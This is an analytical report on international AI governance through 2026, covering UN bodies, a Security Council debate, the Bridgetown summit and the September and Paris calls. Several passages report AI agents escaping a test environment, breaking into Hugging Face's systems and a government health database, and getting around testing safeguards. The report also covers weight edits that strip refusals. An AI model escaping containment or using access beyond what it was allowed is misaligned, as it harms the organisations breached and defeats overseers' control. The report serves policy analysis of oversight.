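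Two differences weaken the comparison. Anyone can join the task force's discussions and help write its standards, whereas the Friends Group supports a code that the G7 has already written. Internet standards also spread because equipment that didn't follow them could not easily connect to the rest of the network. Developers can ignore the Hiroshima code with little consequence, as Meta and xAI have done.

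Letting outsiders adopt a text freely is a good answer to the criticism when they can use it without further help from the group that wrote it. Any parliament can copy the OECD's definition, amend it and enforce the result itself. The answer is much weaker when outsiders need information about dangerous models, because a government outside the group can adopt the G7's principles in full and still learn nothing about what G7 members tell each other. Bogen and colleagues recommend letting organisations from every Friends Group country file reports. That would open the process to developers in the United Arab Emirates, home to two of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments, but not to those in China.

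## The United Nations: resolutions, a scientific panel and a global dialogue

Unlike the G7 and the OECD, the United Nations gives every government a seat. For years the UN mainly produced texts about AI, but in 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of scientists and a meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue, neither of which can make rules. In November 2026 António Guterres, the Secretary-General, asked governments to go further and create, within a year, a common framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

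### Principles and resolutions, 2021 to 2024

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, acted first. In November 2021 its member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, agreeing that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China joined the consensus, which suggests that a recommendation does little to constrain the states that adopt it. The United States was not a member at the time. It rejoined in 2023 and has given notice that it will leave again at the end of December 2026.

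The General Assembly adopted two non-binding resolutions on civilian AI in 2024, both by consensus. The United States drafted the first, in March, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. China drafted the second, in July, on helping developing countries build their own capacity in AI. The two governments supported each other's texts. Less than two years later, the United States voted against the appointment of the scientists chosen for the UN's scientific panel on AI.

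Guterres appointed an advisory body of 39 experts in October 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), looked at seven major AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD principles and the Bletchley Declaration. Seven countries had taken part in all of them and 118 in none.

The experts also considered an international AI agency but decided not to recommend one at that stage. They had heard forecasts ranging from abundance to extinction and did not know which was likelier, so it was hard to say what an agency should be for. They also thought lighter arrangements could fill the gaps between existing bodies. But if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, they said, governments might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. They did not specify how serious or concentrated the risks would have to be, so governments can disagree indefinitely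 about whether that point has come.

The lighter arrangements they proposed included a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. Governments promised both in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted in September 2024. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) quotes the compact's commitment to "enhance international governance of AI for the benefit of humanity".

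### The scientific panel

Governments needed another eleven months to agree on how the two bodies would work. In August 2025 the General Assembly created both in resolution 79/325, without a vote.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms. The Secretary-General invites applications and draws up a list that balances expertise, region and gender, and the General Assembly appoints the people on it. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. The first members came from 37 countries and work in a personal capacity, according to Mila. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) lists Martha Palmer of the United States and Jian Wang of China among the members. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

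During the negotiations, governments argued about how much influence they should have over the panel's scientists. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that developing countries, negotiating as a bloc, wanted a loose channel for governments to guide the panel's administration and a bigger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any such channel. A government that helps to steer a panel may find the panel's conclusions harder to dismiss, but it may also press the scientists to soften them.

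The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour. The other 72 UN members did not vote. The United States has no veto in the General Assembly, so it could not block the appointments.

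The panel will not "set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy", according to UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*. It also has no power to demand information from a company. The co-chairs have chosen to make no policy recommendations because they think doing so would politicise the evidence.

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive one is due in 2027, according to a United Nations (2026) press release. In the preliminary report, the scientists warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. Tanner and colleagues pick out several of the findings:

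- The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.
- The capacity of AI agents for software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling them lag behind.
- Chatbots' habit of flattering and agreeing with their users has links to severe harm to mental health.
- Poorer countries lack influence over how AI develops as well as access to it.

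Much of this overlaps with the *International AI Safety Report*, though the UN panel also covers culture, democracy and children. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told UN News (2026) that the facts about AI's unequal benefits were now "independently verified, and impossible to set aside".

Others are less sure that the panel works independently. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the panel has left open how it understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. Virginia Dignum is a well-informed critic, having sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel. The objection doesn't show that anyone influenced the findings. But the panel cannot give orders and relies mainly on its credibility, so it would do well to respond before its comprehensive report comes out.

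### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The first session of the Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, chaired it. Every member state could attend, along with companies, academics and civil society groups.

Attendance figures differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 4,200 participants and over 170 countries. By either count, far more governments took part than had endorsed any of the summit declarations.

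Guterres later claimed that 111 of the participating countries had never before joined any discussion on AI. This can't be literally true, because ninety countries had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration five months earlier, leaving only about a hundred other UN members. But he was right that the Dialogue included many governments that had no part in the G7's or the OECD's work.

The main disagreement was over priorities. In the six months before the meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. These aims can support each other, since a country without trained staff can't test a model, but they still compete for money and time on the agenda.

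The large powers also wanted different things. The EU's representative, Roberto Viola, called for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. The United States' representative, White House adviser Katie Strickland, spoke about adoption, economic growth and deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty. Guterres asked for a global system of governance, controls on autonomous weapons, a pledge on child safety, and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030.

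The governments did not negotiate a declaration. The co-chairs wrote a summary, in which they found four areas of "emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

1. AI has great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, data, computing power and skills decide which countries benefit, so closing them needs sustained investment.
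3. Governments and developers should protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout an AI system's life.
4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Few governments, if any, would dispute the first three points. None of the four includes a capability threshold, a test or a limit on what a developer may release. Because the summary is the co-chairs' own, it does not commit any government even to these points.

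Before the Geneva meeting, DFRLab hoped in *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) that it would address whether global norms should be voluntary, binding or a mixture. DFRLab also pointed out that the New Delhi Declaration mentions neither the panel nor the Dialogue, although Paris had endorsed both. The summary leaves open whether norms should be binding. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, nevertheless see the Dialogue as a rare opportunity while other options for cooperation are shrinking.

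Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, and Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, led the Dialogue's work on safety. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they propose a formal channel from the panel into the Dialogue, because the scientists and the diplomats work on separate tracks. They also want the UN to assemble a common safety baseline from existing texts, such as the OECD principles, the Hiroshima code and the Seoul commitments, and they want a trust fund to pay for poorer delegations to attend.

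The proposal for a baseline is the most promising of these, because governments could start from texts that many of them have already accepted. It would also test how committed they are to those texts. If a UN body listed the promises made in Seoul as a minimum, companies such as Samsung and Mistral, which did not fully keep theirs, would be falling short of a UN baseline as well as their own commitments.

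The second session will be in New York in May 2027, at the same time as a review of the Global Digital Compact. Under its present mandate, the Dialogue will not meet again after that.

### The Security Council discusses loss of control

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under a British presidency, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In September 2025, South Korea's president chaired another debate, previewed in the same organisation's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

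The meeting of 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the danger of losing control of them. France called the meeting after a summer of incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government database of health statistics.

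Bengio spoke first and told the ambassadors that the agents had done things "that would be crimes if committed by a human". He rejected the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face also addressed the Council. "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman said, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

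The four men disagreed about a good deal, but all wanted better information about incidents. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their requests. Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Altman asked for fast reporting and secure channels for warning others about weaknesses. Amodei proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. Delangue suggested the most disclosure, with companies required to share the full record of what an agent did.

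Amodei also suggested that countries begin with narrow agreements they could all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and build ways to verify compliance. Delangue warned against frightening stories about AI and argued for more open-source tools, so that defenders would not depend on a few companies. His position might be expected, since Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but the company was also the victim of the July attack.

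The five permanent members, each of which has a veto, took the following positions:

| Country | Position on 23 September |
|---|---|
| France | Countries should write rules together within the UN and create a global mechanism to govern AI. |
| United Kingdom | The world needs a single set of standards, which Britain will pursue when it leads the G20 in 2027. |
| United States | International dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". |
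| China | Countries should cooperate, promote open-source models and avoid exclusive technology blocs. |
| Russia | Each state should decide on controls for itself, and talks should be between governments and proceed by consensus. |

The American words come from the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), and the Russian position comes from a Chinese news report, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). Michael Kratsios spoke for the United States, as he had in New Delhi, and this time rejected any global system for controlling superintelligence, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. Russia demanded consensus, which would give every government a veto, and talks between governments, which would presumably exclude the companies.

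The Security Council could legally order every state to act if it decided that some use of AI threatened international peace. It used a similar power in 2004 to require all states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of non-state groups. France has pointed out that AI makes expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, which could support the case for such an order. But any permanent member could veto a resolution, and judging by its statement, the United States would almost certainly vote against a general system of control. A narrow measure on biological weapons might have a better chance, since it would not require a new institution.

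### The Bridgetown summit and Guterres's request

A week before the Council met, Guterres called runaway AI one of three existential threats facing the world, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he said voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied. He made a more specific request on 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados held jointly in Bridgetown.

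More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society took part, according to another Chinese report, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). The organisers left military AI off the agenda and planned no negotiated text. They expected a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts to attend, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

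Small countries had a particular interest in the subject. Before the summit, Gill said that rich countries had 500 teams to respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries had six. In answer to questions, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that a frontier developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a model in an emergency. She wanted the switch to be a condition of sale. Barbados could write that into a contract without waiting for a treaty, but it is a small customer, and a supplier might give up the sale rather than agree.

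The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Although its title refers to safety, the part that Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes is about capacity. It calls on governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of computer chips that countries could share, and urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, which national leaders addressed in a separate call.

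Guterres went further, asking member states to develop "within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists six things the framework should include. The table compares them with existing arrangements.

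| What Guterres asked for | Closest existing arrangement | What governments have not agreed on |
|---|---|---|
| Shared safety measures | The Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima code, both voluntary | A minimum for every frontier developer |
| Common approaches to testing | Joint exercises by a network of national institutes, without China | Tests whose results every country would accept |
| Clear safeguards and standards | Laws in the EU and a few American states | A standard for all UN members |
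| Basic transparency requirements | Voluntary reports to the OECD, and legal duties in some places | A duty to report to an international body |
| Independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models | National institutes, often working with the developer's consent | Who would do the overseeing, and with what access |
| Support for every country | Scattered training and aid; Guterres has proposed a global fund | Who would pay |

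No government has yet agreed to the deadline or to letting an international overseer examine the models its companies build. French and British ministers have spoken in favour of global rules, but neither country has accepted this framework.

It is also unclear how strong the framework is meant to be. Three days before the summit, Gill described it as "not a treaty" and "not regulation", and said that countries could use it to build their own safety systems. Guterres said in Bridgetown that no single model would suit every country. The next day, he told the Security Council that the framework should include common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to "evaluate and verify" risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. Guidelines for national use would be easy to adopt and need little oversight. Independent experts could check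 frontier models only if someone gave them access, which is much closer to what the United States rejected in September.

Guterres's term ends on 31 December. Governments had not yet chosen his successor when he spoke, but he said he would advise that person to make control of AI a priority.

### Legitimacy, speed and skill

In Bridgetown, Guterres argued that the UN had the legitimacy to lead because it was the only body where the whole world was represented. The advisory body's finding that 118 countries had joined none of the main initiatives outside the UN supports his argument. People in those countries use frontier models and may suffer if one goes wrong, but they have no say over the rules. Interest is also growing, with AI mentioned in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022.

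But if legitimacy comes from representing governments, the UN has to take their priorities seriously, and before Geneva governments put capacity ahead of safety. The Bridgetown Call to Action's emphasis on investment fits those priorities better than Guterres's request for oversight does. Universal membership also doesn't mean that every member consents. The country with the most computing power voted against the panel, and it can refuse to open its companies' models no matter how many other countries vote the other way.

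The UN's record on speed is mixed. Governments promised a scientific panel in September 2024, and the panel published its first report 21 months later. At the growth rate the panel gives, AI agents' capacity for software tasks would have grown at least eightfold in that time. The summit series produced an interim scientific report about six months after the Bletchley summit. Most of the UN's delay came from governments, which took eleven months to agree on the panel's terms and almost six more to appoint its members. The scientists then produced their report in under five months. They also published a brief on misaligned AI agents within about two months of the attack on Hugging Face. The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to complete a full cycle, so the AI panel's scientists have worked very fast by UN standards.

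Technical expertise also varies across UN bodies. The scientific panel has expertise but depends on what companies and outside researchers disclose, and no UN body tests unreleased frontier models as the British and American institutes do. The Security Council has the greatest legal power but very little expertise. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* finds that the Council has no structured access to technical advice on AI and struggles to establish who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. The permanent members do not agree enough to create a special committee, so the Center recommends regular briefings and better use of the experts the Council already has.

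The UN is therefore better placed to gather evidence and hear from every country than to inspect a model before its release. The Global Dialogue, where countries are heard, is temporary, and the last session governments have authorised is six months before Guterres's deadline of November 2027.

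## The leaders' calls of September and November 2026

On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating an international institution for stronger oversight of AI. This was two months before Guterres asked UN members for stronger oversight in his speech in Bridgetown. On 9 November, a partly different group of governments signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security together with companies. Neither text is legally binding, and the United States and China have signed neither.

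### How the September call began

Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, started the September call. They wanted to keep the most advanced models under human control, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Støre's message was that people had to get better control of AI, Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen reported in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (2026). The two leaders published the call as the UN's annual gathering of world leaders opened in New York, two days before the Security Council discussed the same subject.

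In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders gave two reasons for their call. AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and leading scientists and executives were warning that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. The leaders named no company, but their description of the incidents fits the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, signed the call two days before he disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database.

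Norway has since planned to use its proposal in regional work too. It will chair digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027 and will make the safety of frontier AI its main priority, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). All eight of those countries except Sweden and Lithuania were on the call's first list of signatories.

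### What the leaders asked for

The leaders made one request each to companies, governments and the members of the UN.

The leaders asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described this as a call for "binding safety measures". The word "mandatory" supports that reading, but the request was made to companies, and only a government can make testing mandatory. The leaders did not promise to pass such laws themselves. Testing before release would also have come too late to prevent the July escape of OpenAI's agents, which happened during a test.

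The leaders asked governments and regional organisations for common standards, more transparency and shared reports of serious safety incidents. They also said that countries in every region should have access to scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation". That access could help a country such as Kenya, which signed the call and will use frontier models built elsewhere, but the leaders did not discuss who would pay for it.

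The request to UN members was the most ambitious. The leaders asked them to build on existing mechanisms and to explore creating a body that could set standards, "enable verification", and call governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold. In practice, this might work as follows for a model that can carry out AI research without human help:

1. The institution's members agree on what such a model would have to do, and on a test that shows whether it can do it.
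2. Someone runs the test on a company's most capable model, or checks the results of the company's own tests.
3. If the model passes the threshold, the institution calls its member states together to decide what to do.

The leaders left the hardest parts of each step open. They did not propose any thresholds. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors into a company or agreeing on methods for national institutes to use. The leaders also did not suggest what governments should do once they had met. The institution would not be a global AI regulator in the full sense, because only a national government could order a company to stop.

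A duty to meet would still be useful. At present, governments discuss the loss of control over AI when a summit host or a member of the Security Council puts it on the agenda. A threshold fixed in advance would take that choice away from the host and make it harder for a government to argue that it was too early for talks.

The main difficulty is that a company in the United States may well be the first to cross a threshold, perhaps months before it releases the model. Unless the company or the American government told the institution, other states might not know they had a reason to meet.

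The leaders asked UN members only to "explore" creating the institution, which commits nobody to creating it. Canada, a signatory, has proposed an international board for AI, but the call contains no design, budget or deadline.

### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

Macron held his meeting at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. About 50 people took part in person or by video, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Macron cited "real risks to our collective security", according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*.

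The signatories presented their text as a continuation of earlier work, citing the Hiroshima Process, the companies' commitments from Seoul, the G7's meeting on AI at Evian, the Security Council's debate and the September call. They did not mention the declarations governments signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi.

None of the Paris Call's verbs are legally binding, but some promise action while others only acknowledge that something matters. The table separates the two kinds, using the text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

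| Commitment | Promises to act | Hedged wording |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evaluation | Everyone is "committed to establishing" a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks. Everyone will "agree to publish" findings in a standard format and create a public repository. | Only "non-sensitive" findings count. The repository "could" include test methods and results. |
| Accountability | Everyone will "commit to ensure strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Developers "commit to disclose" what their models can do and their known risks, and "commit to implement" ways to shut them down. | Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments "recognize the need" for clear rules on liability. |
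| Incident reporting and early warning | Everyone is "committed to" sharing information and to early warning systems. Governments "commit to offer" confidential channels for whistleblowers. | Everyone will "recognize the value" of stronger reporting, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". |

The promise to publish evaluations is useful because outsiders will be able to check in a year's time whether the public repository exists. But the text leaves open who decides which findings are sensitive. If the developer decides, it can leave out the results that would worry people most. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report on how a model helped a tester design a pathogen could be dangerous.

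How much "strict compliance" requires of a company depends on the national authorities, although it sounds like the firmest of the promises. Where a government has set no safety standards for frontier models, a company has nothing to comply with. The promise would mean more in the EU, which has binding rules, than in Britain, which has no dedicated AI law.

The promise about independent evaluation is the most heavily qualified. Besides the phrase in the table, the sentence contains a second "as appropriate" and requires evaluation to be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that lets outsiders test its models for only a few days before release could continue that practice unchanged. The Paris text is clearly weaker on this point than the September call, whose signatories asked for mandatory tests and sufficient access.

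### The shutdown promise

The developers' promise to build shutdown mechanisms goes further, covering training and internal use as well as released models. A developer that signed the Paris Call should therefore be able to stop an agent that misbehaves in its own research department. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally before anyone outside has examined them.

The developers' promise covers only model operations "within their control". If an agent copies itself to someone else's server, the developer's switch may no longer reach it, though this is one of the cases in which people would most want a switch. The switch may also not reach a model whose weights anyone can download. The developers acknowledged a related danger, "abliteration", in which someone edits a model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests. They agreed that it is important to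 address this while preserving the benefits of open models, but promised no particular measure.

The developers also promised to have a shutdown mechanism without agreeing when to use it. The Paris Call has no equivalent of the risk thresholds in the Seoul commitments. A company could build an effective mechanism, see a model become dangerous, and decide for commercial reasons not to shut it down, without breaking its promise.

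### Incidents, liability and whistleblowers

Governments and companies already had many proposals for sharing information about incidents, including those Bengio, Altman and Amodei had put to the Security Council in September. In Paris they called rapid alert systems "essential" and wanted warnings to cover "precursor signals" as well as actual harm. One example might be an agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment. Other developers could learn from such a near miss what to look for before anyone was harmed.

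However, they agreed only that it was worth exploring whether an alert system would help and what it might cover. They did not set one up or decide which incidents everyone must report. This was a cautious result for a meeting held four months after the attack on Hugging Face. The company signed the Paris Call, although its chief executive had asked the Security Council for much fuller disclosure.

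The passage on liability is similarly tentative. Governments recognised that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. Nothing in the Paris text would help Barbados collect the kind of compensation Mia Mottley called for in Bridgetown two weeks later.

The governments' clearest promise was to offer confidential channels through which employees and others could report serious risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. Each government can set up a channel without waiting for the others, though it may need a new law to protect the people who use it. These channels could reveal problems that companies left out of their published evaluations. They would be less useful to an employee in San Francisco, because a foreign government has little power to stop an American company from dismissing its staff.

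### Who signed, and when

The list of signatories to the September call changed over the first few days. The Finnish president's office announced the call on 21 September with 22 leaders from 20 countries, including two Finns and Ursula von der Leyen, who signed as president of the European Commission. The next day, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission.

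The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries and ten companies for the Paris Call on 9 November and stated that others could still join. The Dutch government's list of 10 November has nine countries and nine companies. It adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company, which may have withdrawn or been left out by mistake. News reports on the evening of 10 November still gave the earlier figures.

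| | September call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| First count | 21 September: 20 countries and the European Commission | 9 November: 6 countries and 10 companies |
| Later count | 22 September: 21 countries and the European Commission | 10 November: 9 countries and 9 companies |
| Countries on both lists | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway | The same five |
| Countries on one list only | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates (list of 21 September) | France, Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom (list of 10 November) |
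| Companies | None | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia; Sakana AI on the first list only |
| Notable absences | United States, China, United Kingdom, France, Japan, India | United States, China, India, Germany; Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI |

Eleven of the 20 countries on the first September list belong to NATO, so many of America's allies were publicly asking for the kind of institution that the US government rejects. South Africa had stayed out of the much milder New Delhi Declaration but joined this call. No Latin American country and no country that had hosted an AI summit was on the first list.

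The headline of Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* drew attention to France's absence. France may have preferred to lead an initiative of its own. Opposition to global rules is an unlikely explanation, because two days later France asked the Security Council for a global mechanism to govern AI. France, Britain and Japan all signed the Paris Call, which does not propose a new institution. That may have made it easier for them to accept, but their reasons may have differed.

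Fewer governments signed the Paris Call, but support was not necessarily falling. Macron's text included promises by companies, and some governments may not have had time to consider it. Still, 15 of the 20 countries on the first September list had not signed by 10 November, including Germany, the EU's largest economy.

Only five of the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments signed in Paris: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Some of the new signatories do not build frontier models. Synthesia, for example, makes video-production software. Mistral had still not kept its Seoul promise by June, which is a reason to wait and see whether it honors what it signed in Paris.

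### A call that "lacks teeth"

The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc also notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. CeSIA's complaint is fair, because the signatories set no deadline, capability threshold or penalty, and gave nobody the job of checking whether they keep their commitments.

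The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list "verification" among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian version leaves it out. Canada may have published an earlier draft. Where the word does appear, it is in a summary of the discussion and not in any of the three commitments.

A defender of the Paris Call could reply that an enforceable text would have attracted fewer companies, and that governments can add penalties later, as California did after companies had made voluntary promises. Some safety groups evidently thought the Call worth supporting. The Canadian list includes SaferAI, which had given the companies' frameworks low scores, and LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's organisation. But the reply would be stronger if the signatories had set themselves a deadline, as the companies did at Seoul.

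### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain did not sign the September call in its first days, although its prime minister, Andy Burnham, was planning his own global agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker. Signing a request for a new institution that Washington opposed might have made that role harder.

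On 22 September Burnham told the UN General Assembly that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He wanted the group to agree on common principles and standards that would give governments the transparency and access they need, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). In the same speech he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and defence, as Stan reported in *'Rise to this moment'* (2026), although the US government rejected the global rules he was proposing.

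Burnham gave more detail to the House of Commons Liaison Committee on 30 November. He had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute about companies using AI to build their next models. The institute was highly uncertain how far this would go, but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

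He hopes the G20 will agree on a "Manchester Compact" built around four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) sets out:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
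- AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies. They would have far better access than the Paris Call requires, but may find it harder to stay independent after years alongside a company's staff. The guardrail on control is more of a goal than a rule, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very capable model will do what people want. A government therefore could not simply order a company to comply.

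Burnham chose the word "guardrails" for diplomatic reasons. He told the committee that he wanted everyone to be "talking the same language" and that he had taken the word from President Trump, who had agreed a voluntary accord with AI companies at the White House in September.

The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the December G20 summit in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The offer may be the most practical part of the plan, because a government can use British help to test a model without waiting for the G20 to agree.

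Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting would let companies face one set of standards instead of many. But Britain would be asking other countries to accept independent checks that it has not made compulsory at home. A law requiring tests of frontier models sold in Britain would show other governments how such checks work, and would remain in force if the talks failed.

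Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which summarises an analysis by Politico, compares Burnham's plan with Gordon Brown's use of the G20 to strengthen financial regulation after the crash of 2008. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because Brown's colleagues already had national regulators with legal power over banks, whereas few governments have similar power over frontier developers. Enikos also lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements within the British government and a tight timetable among the obstacles.

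The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, and it normally works by consensus. At least eight of those countries have signed one of the two calls, but the United States, China and India have signed neither. Burnham could probably get all the members to accept general principles, as they did in 2019 when the G20 drew on the OECD's. Independent checks on developers will be much harder to agree on. If the United States or China refuses them, he can still gather a coalition of willing countries, but it might be much the same group that had already signed in Paris.

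## Proposed designs for a global AI body

The leaders who signed the September call asked for an international institution but did not design one. Researchers, the heads of two AI companies and Canada's prime minister have proposed designs, nearly all modelled on existing organisations. Those organisations work in very different ways. The nuclear agency sends inspectors to individual sites, while the aviation agency audits governments. Members of the Financial Stability Board review each other's rules, and the climate panel only reports on the science. The American brokers' regulator can expel a firm from its industry, but only in the United States.

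### Inspecting sites, like the nuclear agency

The IAEA's right to inspect comes from two treaties. Its own Statute, which took effect in 1957, allows it to inspect nuclear sites in states that consent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires all its parties to consent except the five that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China.

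The agency calls its inspections "safeguards". They work roughly like checking the stock in a warehouse.

1. The state declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the designs of the plants that hold it.
2. Inspectors compare the state's records with what they find. They weigh and sample material, seal containers, and install cameras that keep recording between visits.
3. If material is missing, the state has to explain why. The agency treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so it tries to inspect often enough to notice a loss of that size in time for governments to act.
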